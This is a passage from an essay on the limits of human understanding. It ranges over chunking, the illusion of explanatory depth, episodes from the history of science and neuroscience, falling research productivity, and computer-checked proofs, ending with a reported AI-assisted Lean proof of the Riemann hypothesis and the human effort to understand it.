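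Working with other people helps too. In 2006 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked students to crack a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of students working separately, while pairs did only as well as the better of two students working separately. The code was small enough for everyone in a group to follow all the reasoning. A larger problem has to be divided, and then each member receives only a brief summary of the others' conclusions, because the same limit on how much a person can take in at once still applies. How well a diagram, a chunk or a team works therefore depends on whether what it leaves out is unimportant.

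### Six variables, whole and in halves

Suppose whether a loaf of bread turns out well depends on six conditions, each with two settings: the flour is strong or weak, the yeast fresh or old, the rising time long or short, the oven hot or moderate, the air in it steamy or dry, and the loaf in a tin or on a bare stone. If the effect of each condition can depend on all the others, the baker needs a table of 2⁶ = 64 results. The baker cannot say what steam does without knowing the other five settings, which have 32 possible combinations. This is a six-way interaction, and the academics in Halford's study were already guessing at five-way interactions.

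Suppose that the flour, yeast and rising time affect the result only through whether the dough has risen well. The baker can use a table of 8 lines to find out whether it has, and a second table of 16 lines to find the result for each combination of risen or unrisen dough with the three oven settings. Together the tables have 24 lines instead of 64. More importantly, the baker never has to consider more than four conditions at once, because "well risen" has become a chunk that stands for the first three.

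This works only because a single fact passes from one half of the process to the other. Suppose that old yeast also makes the dough sour, and that sour dough burns in a hot oven however well it has risen. The baker now has to carry two facts forward, and the second table grows to five conditions and 32 lines. One more such link would bring it back to 64 lines. The baker can still say "well risen", but the phrase no longer covers everything that matters, and someone who relies on it will sometimes burn the bread without knowing why.

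Most possible tables do not divide. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in 64 lines with "good" or "bad". For any three conditions chosen to come first, at most 2⁸ × 2¹⁶ = 2²⁴ of these tables divide as the baker's first one did. There are 20 ways to choose the three conditions, so at most one table in 55 billion divides this way. If the world's systems were a random sample of the possible ones, chunking would be almost useless.

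In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In a building, for example, temperatures even out quickly within each room and slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes, an engineer can study one room and ignore the rest. Over a day, each room affects the others only through its average temperature, so the engineer needs only one number per room.

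Simon's reason is that complex things usually develop from simpler ones that are stable by themselves. He imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever a customer interrupts, whatever the watchmaker is putting together falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger stable unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, Tempus needs about 2,000 times as many steps as Hora to finish a watch. Simon argues that evolution likewise favours systems built from stable units.

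Simon's watchmaker argument makes it likely that many natural systems divide into parts that interact weakly, but not that all do. Simon also warned that complex systems without this structure might largely escape people's observation and understanding. If so, the systems science has explained are a biased sample, since researchers have made the most progress on those that divide this way. It is unclear whether trained neural networks do. Backpropagation adjusts all of a network's parameters together rather than assembling it from stable units. Training might still produce weakly interacting parts, but the watchmaker argument gives no reason to expect it.

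This kind of limit depends partly on the mind and partly on the system. Suppose six conditions affect how a loaf of bread turns out, and their effects can't be separated. People can only look up the result in a table, but a creature that could relate six conditions at once would understand it. That advantage would soon run out, because each further yes-or-no condition doubles the table. With 60 conditions that all interact, the table has more than a billion billion lines, and being able to relate slightly more conditions at once would not help.

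### Feeling that one understands

The academics who faced five-way interactions knew they were lost, and their confidence fell along with their scores. People are much worse at noticing when they lack an explanation. In the first of a series of experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002, 16 graduate students at Yale rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a helicopter. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, and fell further after a question that tested a crucial part of the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Waytz, 2017) uses the example of a refrigerator, which most people would say they understand until somebody asked for the details.

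The illusion is more than general overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil found that people judged their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and recipes much more accurately than their knowledge of how devices work. One likely reason is that people can watch a lock work as they turn the key and mistake this for knowing what happens inside. Capital cities leave less room for confusion because the name either comes to mind or does not. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also exposes people's illusions about unrelated things.

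*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the illusion can affect scientific thinking as well as lay thinking. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes that recent work suggests scientists may not be so different. In his view, science succeeds anyway because scientists learn how to draw on understanding beyond their own. This works well, but it makes the illusion harder to spot, since a scientist can easily mistake a colleague's explanation for their own.

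People can tell whether they understand something or only feel that they do when they have to use that understanding. Someone who understands a lock, for example, can say what will happen if one of its pins is too short, and a locksmith can check the answer. No expert can check an explanation of a system that nobody understands yet. The only test is whether the explanation lets people predict or change something they could not before, and a vague explanation can pass by luck if the new cases are too similar to the old ones.

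These experiments test for only one of two possible errors, which is thinking you understand something when you don't. The opposite error is to mistake bafflement for a limit, as McGinn's critics accuse him of doing. Faloon made this error on the fourth day, when he was sure he had reached his limit at nine digits.

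## What the history of science shows

Steve Faloon got past his supposed limit the next day. Philosophers and scientists have also been wrong about the limits of understanding in whole subjects, and optimists like to cite these mistakes. But other limits have held, and some successes may not count as understanding.

### Declared limits

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could work out the distances, sizes and motions of the stars but would never learn what stars are made of, since chemists need samples and nobody can fetch a piece of a star. Two decades earlier, the optician Joseph Fraunhofer had already recorded the evidence that would refute Comte when he mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out that each element absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths,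 so scientists could use the dark lines to identify elements in the Sun's outer layers. Astronomers were soon identifying elements in other stars. In 1868 they noticed a line in sunlight that matched no known element, and they later named the new element helium, which chemists did not isolate on Earth until 1895.

Comte's mistaken prediction that we would never know the chemical composition of the stars shows the risk of inferring a permanent limit from current tools. It is weaker evidence against McGinn's view that humans cannot form the concepts needed to explain consciousness, because Comte already had the concept of a chemical element and lacked only a way to detect one at a distance.

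Du Bois-Reymond's limits are a better test, since they concern explanation itself. He ended his 1872 lecture with the word "ignorabimus", Latin for "we shall not know", and in 1880 he drew up a list of seven "world riddles":

| Riddle | His verdict | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| What matter and force are | Insoluble | Physicists can describe in detail what particles do; philosophers dispute whether there is more to know |
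| Where motion came from | Insoluble | Physicists no longer ask this; a related question, why the early universe was so orderly, is open |
| How life began | Soluble | Chemists have found many plausible steps but no agreed route |
| Why living things look designed | Soluble | Solved by natural selection |
| How sensation arises | Insoluble | Open |
| How thought and language arose | Soluble | Partly understood |
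| Whether the will is free | Undecided | Disputed |

Emil du Bois-Reymond's list of seven riddles has held up better than his reputation. Only one has clearly been solved, and it was one he expected people to solve. Nobody has solved any of the three he called insoluble in a form he would have accepted. His argument about sensation was also close to Colin McGinn's. He claimed that even someone who knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain would not see why it felt anything. Still, this record is limited to seven riddles and a century and a half.

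In 1900 David Hilbert said that mathematics contains no problem that must remain unsettled, and he set out a list of open problems. The tenth asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. Hilbert would have counted this as an answer, because he had said that a proof of impossibility also settles a problem. People have therefore proved that some limits exist, but this one applies to anything that works by following rules, including computers, and isn't specific to human brains.

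### Newton and the intelligible world

Chomsky thinks physics reached a limit of human understanding in the seventeenth century and that most people have forgotten it. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries believed the world was a machine whose parts move one another by contact. This "mechanical philosophy" was also their test of understanding. Galileo held that people understand something only if a craftsman could in principle build a device that reproduces it.

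Newton's theory of gravity failed this test because it has the Sun pulling on the Earth across empty space. As *The Mysteries of Nature* recounts, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens called the principle absurd, and Leibniz objected that Newton had given no physical explanation. Newton largely agreed, calling action at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. He looked for a physical cause of gravity for the rest of his life.

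On Chomsky's reading, physicists never overcame this difficulty but lowered their aim from finding the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories of it. The historian Thomas Kuhn estimated that Newton's physics took forty years to displace Descartes's, even in British universities. In the nineteenth century, Friedrich Lange wrote that people had grown so used to abstract forces that action at a distance no longer troubled them. In 1927 Bertrand Russell dismissed the old worry as hardly more than a prejudice.

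Einstein's general theory of relativity later removed the action at a distance in Newton's theory of gravity, as the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *the mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) points out. In Einstein's theory, matter curves the space and time around it, and changes in the curvature spread no faster than light. The post concludes that this vindicated the mechanical philosophy. That goes too far, because no craftsman could build a curved four-dimensional space-time, and Boudry and colleagues note that physicists cannot picture one as easily as they picture an apple falling from a tree.

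But Einstein did remove action at a distance, the feature of Newton's theory that Newton himself could not accept. Newton's bafflement was a sign of a real gap in his theory, and people eventually filled it. This counts against Hume's claim that Newton had returned nature's secrets to an obscurity in which they "ever will remain", and against taking bafflement as a sign that an explanation is out of reach.

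The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt disagrees with Chomsky about what physicists lost. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Whether they can depends on their training as well as on the theory. Suppose a planet moved to a circular orbit four times as far from the Sun. A student who has worked with Newton's law for a few weeks can see immediately that its year would be more than four times as long, because its path would be four times as long and the Sun's weaker pull would make it travel more slowly. The exact calculation shows that it would travel at half the speed, so its year would be eight times as long.

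Understanding here means grasping how things depend on one another. By de Regt's standard, physicists did not lower their aim after Newton, because they learned to use a new kind of theory and it became as intelligible to them as clockwork had been to Galileo. The old standard could also lead to errors. Galileo refused to believe that the Moon causes the tides, and wrongly explained them by the Earth's motion making the seas slosh about.

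The two views differ on where the standard comes from. Chomsky thinks the expectation of contact between objects is largely inborn, in which case training would let physicists work around it but not remove it. De Regt needs to show only that physicists become skilled at using the theory. Both could be right, since a physicist may be fully comfortable with Newton's law and still find it odd that nothing connects the Sun to the Earth. If so, the feeling was worth having, because the law didn't explain how the Sun acts on the Earth.

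Another of Chomsky's historical examples is more hopeful than his first. Although he is one of the best-known believers in permanent mysteries, he describes an apparently hopeless gap in explanation that closed. In the eighteenth century the chemist Joseph Black advised his colleagues to accept chemical affinity, the tendency of substances to combine, as a fact they could not explain, just as Newton had accepted gravity. For well over a century, chemists built a successful science on rules that nobody could derive from physics. As late as 1927, Russell wrote that chemical laws could not at present be reduced to physical ones. Soon afterwards, quantum theory explained how atoms bond, and chemistry hardly had to change, because the mistake had been in the physics. Chomsky recommends similar patience to those who study the mind and the brain.

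### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the hardest case for the claim that physicists can get used to anything. In one standard experiment, a photon (a particle of light) meets a half-silvered mirror, from which it can take either of two routes. The routes come together at a second half-silvered mirror, with detectors A and B beyond it. To predict where the photon will arrive, physicists give each route to a detector a number called an amplitude. They add the amplitudes for that detector and square the total to get a probability. Amplitudes are complex numbers in general, but if the routes are equally long, simple fractions will do:

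| | Amplitudes at A | Probability at A | Amplitudes at B | Probability at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | ½ + ½ = 1 | 1 | ½ − ½ = 0 | 0 |
| One route blocked | ½ | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |

With both routes open, every photon arrives at A. If someone blocks one route, half the photons hit the obstacle and a quarter of the total arrive at B, where none arrived before. Anyone who can add fractions can predict this, but physicists disagree about what a photon does between the mirrors when both routes are open.

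Physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate the strength of an electron's magnetism, and measurements agree with the result to about one part in a trillion. Yet when *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025 about what the theory means, only 36% supported the most popular interpretation. The theory can also be written in different mathematical forms. Boudry and colleagues describe a version that replaces the usual amplitudes with Wigner functions, which behave much like ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. Both versions give the same predictions, and physicists do not try to agree on which is the true picture.

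*The Mysteries of Nature* cites Paul Dirac's 1930 textbook, where he wrote that physics no longer tries to provide pictures of how the world works, only a way of looking at its laws that makes their consistency obvious. The paper treats this as the same retreat that followed Newton.

Boudry and colleagues argue instead that physicists develop intuition as they learn. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, but experts often know what sort of answer to expect before calculating, and so pass de Regt's test. They can also sense that an answer is wrong without being able to say why. Boudry and colleagues quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that the ideas that the Earth moves, that microbes can kill and that solid objects are mostly empty space once offended common sense just as badly.

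McCauley's comparison has a weakness. People who found it hard to believe that the Earth moves could still picture it moving, for instance as a ball circling a lamp. After a century of quantum mechanics, no physicist has a comparable picture of an amplitude of minus a half. Physicists do develop intuition, but it is mostly a feel for how the mathematics behaves.

This does not make quantum mechanics a case of cognitive closure, because people found the theory and can use it. If there is also a fact about which interpretation is true, people may never learn it. Some interpretations make exactly the same predictions, however, so no experiment could decide between them for any other creature either. (Others, such as theories in which quantum states collapse spontaneously, predict slightly different results, and physicists are testing them.)

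### A chip open to inspection

Physicists cannot look inside a photon, so perhaps they are missing information. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system about which they had all the information they could want. They treated the processor from an early Atari games console as a brain. A team of enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of such a chip, photographed the inside and mapped all 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. A simulator built from the map could show the voltage on every wire as the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*, and Jonas and Kording treated these three games as an animal's behaviours.

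Jonas and Kording then applied the standard methods of neuroscience:

| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some | No transistor is specific to a game; they do simple jobs such as adding |
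| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few followed the last pixel's brightness closely | The ones examined have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some real connections | In one game, it missed a link that engineers know is there |
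| Summarise all the activity as a few patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | They give little idea of how the chip processes information |

The methods missed how the chip carries out instructions, which computer science students learn as undergraduates. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two stored numbers, the chip sends them to an adder circuit, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. Someone who knows this, and knows how to build an adder from simpler circuits, can work down from the whole chip to single transistors.

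The study shows that people can have perfect data about a comprehensible system and still not understand it. Although it sometimes makes people gloomy about neuroscience, it is not evidence of a limit on understanding, because people understand this chip completely. A long run of failures on some other system might therefore mean only that researchers have the wrong methods.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. They simulated only the start of each game, and say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Engineers also designed the chip in modules and know what those modules are. Someone who already has the idea of an adder can look for one in the chip, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a brain.

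### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, less than a tenth the number of transistors on the chip. In 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through thousands of microscope images, John White and his colleagues published a map of the worm's neural connections. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 electrical junctions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) points out that the map combines parts of several worms, though later researchers have made more maps.

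Four decades later, people still cannot derive the worm's behaviour from the map. The functions of many of the worm's neurons are unknown, according to *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024). Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the map directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Predictions from a model based on the wiring scored below zero, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the recorded responses and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time.

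One reason is that a wiring map shows which neurons connect but often not how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Another is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to. When Randi and colleagues repeated the test on mutant worms in which much of this signalling fails, the map's predictions were somewhat better, though still poor.

The map of the worm's neural connections is still useful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that allows only the connections on the map but learns their strengths from recordings. In worms not used in the fitting, the model's match to the measured responses was 92% as good as the match between repeated measurements. Shuffling the connections made the model much worse, and adding connections missing from the map did not improve it. So the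 wiring constrains the worm's activity, but researchers have to measure the activity to find out how.

Predicting behaviour from neural activity is harder still. BAAIWorm, the most ambitious simulation of the worm's nerves and body, reproduces its zigzag crawl towards food. It includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls it a model of a specific kind of behaviour rather than of the whole nervous system. In *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, Cohen and Dunkel (2026) wrote that no existing end-to-end model predicted an animal's movements from its neural activity. They built one for the worm that covers crawling forwards, reversing and turning. It uses 12 neurons, and they fitted it to recordings rather than deriving it from the map.

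Predicting the worm's neural activity by brute force takes a great deal of data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict this activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

In the fruit fly, which has hundreds of times as many neurons, the wiring explains more of the animal's behaviour. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple simulated neurons. Without training the network, they put it in a simulated body and let it walk around obstacles in nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour. The simulated flies reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers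 shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, the figure fell to 18%. The measured wiring therefore contributes a great deal to finding an odour.

The simulation also shows the limits of the wiring map. The researchers had to write their own rules for turning odours into nerve signals and nerve signals into steps. One steering neuron turns a real fly towards the side of the body the neuron is on, but activating it in the model tends to turn the fly the other way. In the model, an odour activated 68% of the cells in a region that flies use to learn about smells, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, until the researchers reduced one class of connection to 15% of its original strength. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, conclude from the wider literature that wiring maps are necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous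 system.

Like GraphCast, a working simulation is not yet an explanation. But researchers can cut connections in a simulated fly and trace the resulting failure to a particular place, as Minnick and colleagues did with the output of the learning region. Work on the worm also seems unfinished rather than at a limit, because researchers know several things that the map leaves out, can measure some of them, and get better models when they do.

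Mark Humphries is less hopeful about the human brain. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, he argues that people will fully understand it only if there is a finite amount to know, they can get at it, and they can understand what they get. If these conditions are independent and each has a 79% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 49% (0.79³). The percentages are only an illustration, and full understanding is a very high standard. Mechanics understand car engines well enough without knowing everything about them. Humphries suggests the more modest aim of predicting the brain well enough to repair it.

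### The rising cost of research

None of these cases shows that research has reached an absolute limit, but progress could still be slowing as problems get harder, which Boudry and colleagues think is more likely. They quote Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, who wrote that every advance in science makes the next task harder and the need to divide labour more pressing.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that people have to learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it. As the field grows, they must either study for longer or learn a smaller part of it, and people who each know a smaller part need to work in teams. Jones found all three effects in US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade,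 inventors became less likely to move between fields, and teams grew by about 17% per decade. In a separate study, he found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors made their discoveries about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

Longer training is a soft limit on understanding, and it tightens slowly. At the rate of 0.6 years per decade, it would take more than 650 years to use up a forty-year career. Specialisation may matter more, because it divides understanding among more people and each specialist has to take more on trust.

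These trends may have other causes. Universities and employers may demand more qualifications than the work requires, and cheaper travel and communication make large teams easier to run. The burden also grows more slowly than the number of published papers, because people find shorter ways to explain what they know. A student today can learn Newton's mechanics from a textbook in a term without opening the *Principia*, which even Newton's contemporaries found very hard to read.

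Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured research productivity more directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of some quantity by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending adjusted for the cost of hiring researchers. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. They found that research productivity had also fallen in medicine and in work on crop yields.

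The main objection is that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the 2,300 transistors on Intel's first processor in 1971 meant adding 2,300 more. Doubling the roughly 5 billion on a large chip in 2014 meant adding 5 billion, about two million times as many. If that doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, each researcher added about 120,000 times as many transistors. Economists have reasons to prefer percentages, since living standards grow that way, but in percentage terms each researcher's productivity fell steeply even though the number of transistors each one added rose.

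It is also unclear how transistors per chip or bushels per acre relate to understanding, since both measure control. Physicists could come to understand silicon much better in a decade when chips improved slowly, or hardly any better in one when chips improved quickly.

Newer evidence that scientific discoveries have become less disruptive is disputed. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the older work it drew on. The average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. In 2024, however, Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that much of this decline came from errors in the data. Many older papers appeared in the databases with no references, and the formula gave such papers the highest possible score.

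Even a real slowdown need not last, as the sudden improvement in weather forecasting showed. But if machines make prediction easy while explanation still takes years of human study, forecasts could take less work to produce even as understanding them keeps taking more.

### Boundaries that leave no record

These historical examples are subject to selection bias. People remember Comte's claim because it was so clearly wrong, and they would be much less likely to remember a philosopher who rightly called something unknowable. Scientists also choose problems they think they can solve and drop those on which they make no progress. We would therefore expect a long list of solved problems whether or not there are others that people could never solve.

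The problem is worse for questions that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theories that later replaced their own. No eighteenth-century physicist considered curved space-time as an explanation of gravity, though it would have fitted the evidence available. Stanford concludes that scientists today are probably missing good theories too. A theory that no human could ever think of would not appear in any history of science, and neither would the failure to find it. Optimists therefore cannot infer that humans can think of every theory from the fact that people eventually thought of all Stanford's examples.

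The history of science can show a possible limit to human understanding only if people notice that they are missing something, as they do with consciousness. For most of history, they could notice this only through their own failures. Now they can also notice it when a machine makes correct predictions that no one can explain, because its success shows that there is a pattern to find even if no person has found it.

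## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

Unlike a weather model, which can only build up a good record, a mathematical proof settles a question for good, so people can be certain that a result is true without understanding why. This first happened in the 1970s with the four colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps. It happened again in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in number theory.

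### Proofs that nobody can survey

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with the fewest countries. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, merging that country into a neighbour gives a smaller map, so four colours are enough for it. When the country is put back, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the original map did not need a fifth colour. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

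Appel and Haken listed nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that that map could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected to be able to survey a proof, or go through it from start to finish. Nobody could survey the proof of this theorem, so anyone who believed it was relying partly on an experiment, which was running a computer program. Tymoczko imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, starts to announce results without proving them. Because Simon has always been right, the Martians begin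 to write "Simon says" in place of a step in a proof.

Later work removed most of the doubt about the proof of the four color theorem. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a proof with 633 arrangements to check, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to check the whole argument. But a reader who follows the plan of the proof still learns only that all 633 arrangements pass the check, and not any common reason why they do.

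For some theorems there may be no such reason. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked how far the whole numbers, starting from 1, can be coloured red and blue without any triple being all one colour. The answer is 7,824. A list of 7,824 colours, which takes up less than a kilobyte, is enough to show that such a colouring exists. To prove that the colouring can't be extended to 7,825, they had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings of the numbers up to that point, a total with 2,356 digits. They split the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processors dealt with in two days. The proof filled 200 terabytes and would take some 15,000 lifetimes to read at the rate worked out earlier for a language model's parameters.

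Nobody can tell from this proof why the limit is 7,825 rather than 7,900. Each new triple adds a constraint, and the exact point where there are too many to satisfy could be accidental. Or there could be an explanation that nobody has found, just as there was one for the remainder of 1 in the doubling problem.

### Seventeen million lines

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The logarithmic integral, a smooth formula that mathematicians have used since the nineteenth century to estimate such counts, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error is less than √x × ln(x) ÷ (8π) for any *x* above 2,657. When *x* is a million, that limit is about 550. Bernhard Riemann suggested the hypothesis in a different form in 1859: the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, all lie on a single line.

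On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which also covers primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … The only part written for people to read was a four-page announcement. The proof itself was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs in which every step is explicit enough for a program to check. The journalist Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the proof was seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and that only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments.

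Volunteers confirmed the result within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked that Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves this exact statement, and that the proof is valid. For the last check they used several independently written programs, in case one had a bug. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these programs accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

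Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that critics objected to some intermediate definitions as vacuous. If so, those parts of the proof are useless or badly written, but they cannot make the theorem false, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's own definitions and the checkers accept only what follows from the axioms.

Alpöge first said that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he called that figure a joke. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had made the text as long as he could because he finds big numbers funny, and the true length was 60,000 pages. Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

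He does not fully understand the proof either. In the announcement, he wrote that he had guided the work to the right kind of problem, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also wrote that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics it used. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

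### How far people have got with it

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this removed at most about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest developed the theory behind it, much of which was established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

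Rewriting worked much better than deleting. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves exactly the same statements and passed every check. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this assumes that the original corresponds to 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge had made up as a joke. With the corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. This is only a rough guide, since compact code probably needs more explanation per line. Sernau's group also posted an edition of about 300,000 lines with notes for human readers, who will probably learn more from it than from the shorter version.

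People can already follow the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate sets an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes. The bound holds throughout a stretch of numbers, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such stretches arbitrarily far out. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the sums would have to exceed the bound. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left as well.

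The hard estimate is the part that people do not yet understand. Its proof uses chains of "theta lifts", a way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another, and the number of links in a chain grows with the square root of the numbers involved. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, which it does not prove but reduces to thirteen further hypotheses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a shorter derivation but also leaves the central inequality unproved.

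Whether this counts as understanding depends on the standard. Boston Review describes several standards that philosophers have proposed, including being able to reconstruct a proof's plan and having the abilities needed to carry out its reasoning. Number theorists have made good progress toward the first. To meet the second, someone would have to explain why the central inequality holds and say whether the same method would work on related problems.

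### From a first proof to the right one

The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a summer 2026 lecture that mathematicians should care less about who solves a problem first and more about digestion, the work of turning a correct but opaque result into one that people can explain, teach and build on. McBurnett quotes Tao's list of the steps that follow the discovery of a proof: "exposition, refereeing, publication, and canonicalization". Exposition means writing the argument so that others can follow it, and refereeing means having other experts examine it. In canonicalization, a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

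Long before AI, mathematicians looked for new proofs of theorems they had already proved. In 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss proved the law of quadratic reciprocity, which relates the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by different primes. His first proof was correct, but it was long and had many separate cases. He went on to find seven more, partly because he wanted a method that would also work for higher powers.

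AI results can differ greatly in how far they have been digested. On the day Alpöge announced his proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least digested of three new results that Alpöge had worked on with AI. The other two, which he obtained with human colleagues, show that a smooth fluid flow can break down in a finite time, both without friction (the Euler equations) and with it (the Navier–Stokes equations). On the same day the mathematician Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a different proposed proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI.

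| Result | Can people read the proof? | Has a computer checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Euler breakdown | Yes | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | With difficulty; the strategy is clear, but it needs proper writing up | Yes |
| Riemann, by Alpöge and Claude | In outline, but not the central estimate | Yes |
| Riemann, by Masullo | Yes, but readers have reported problems | No |

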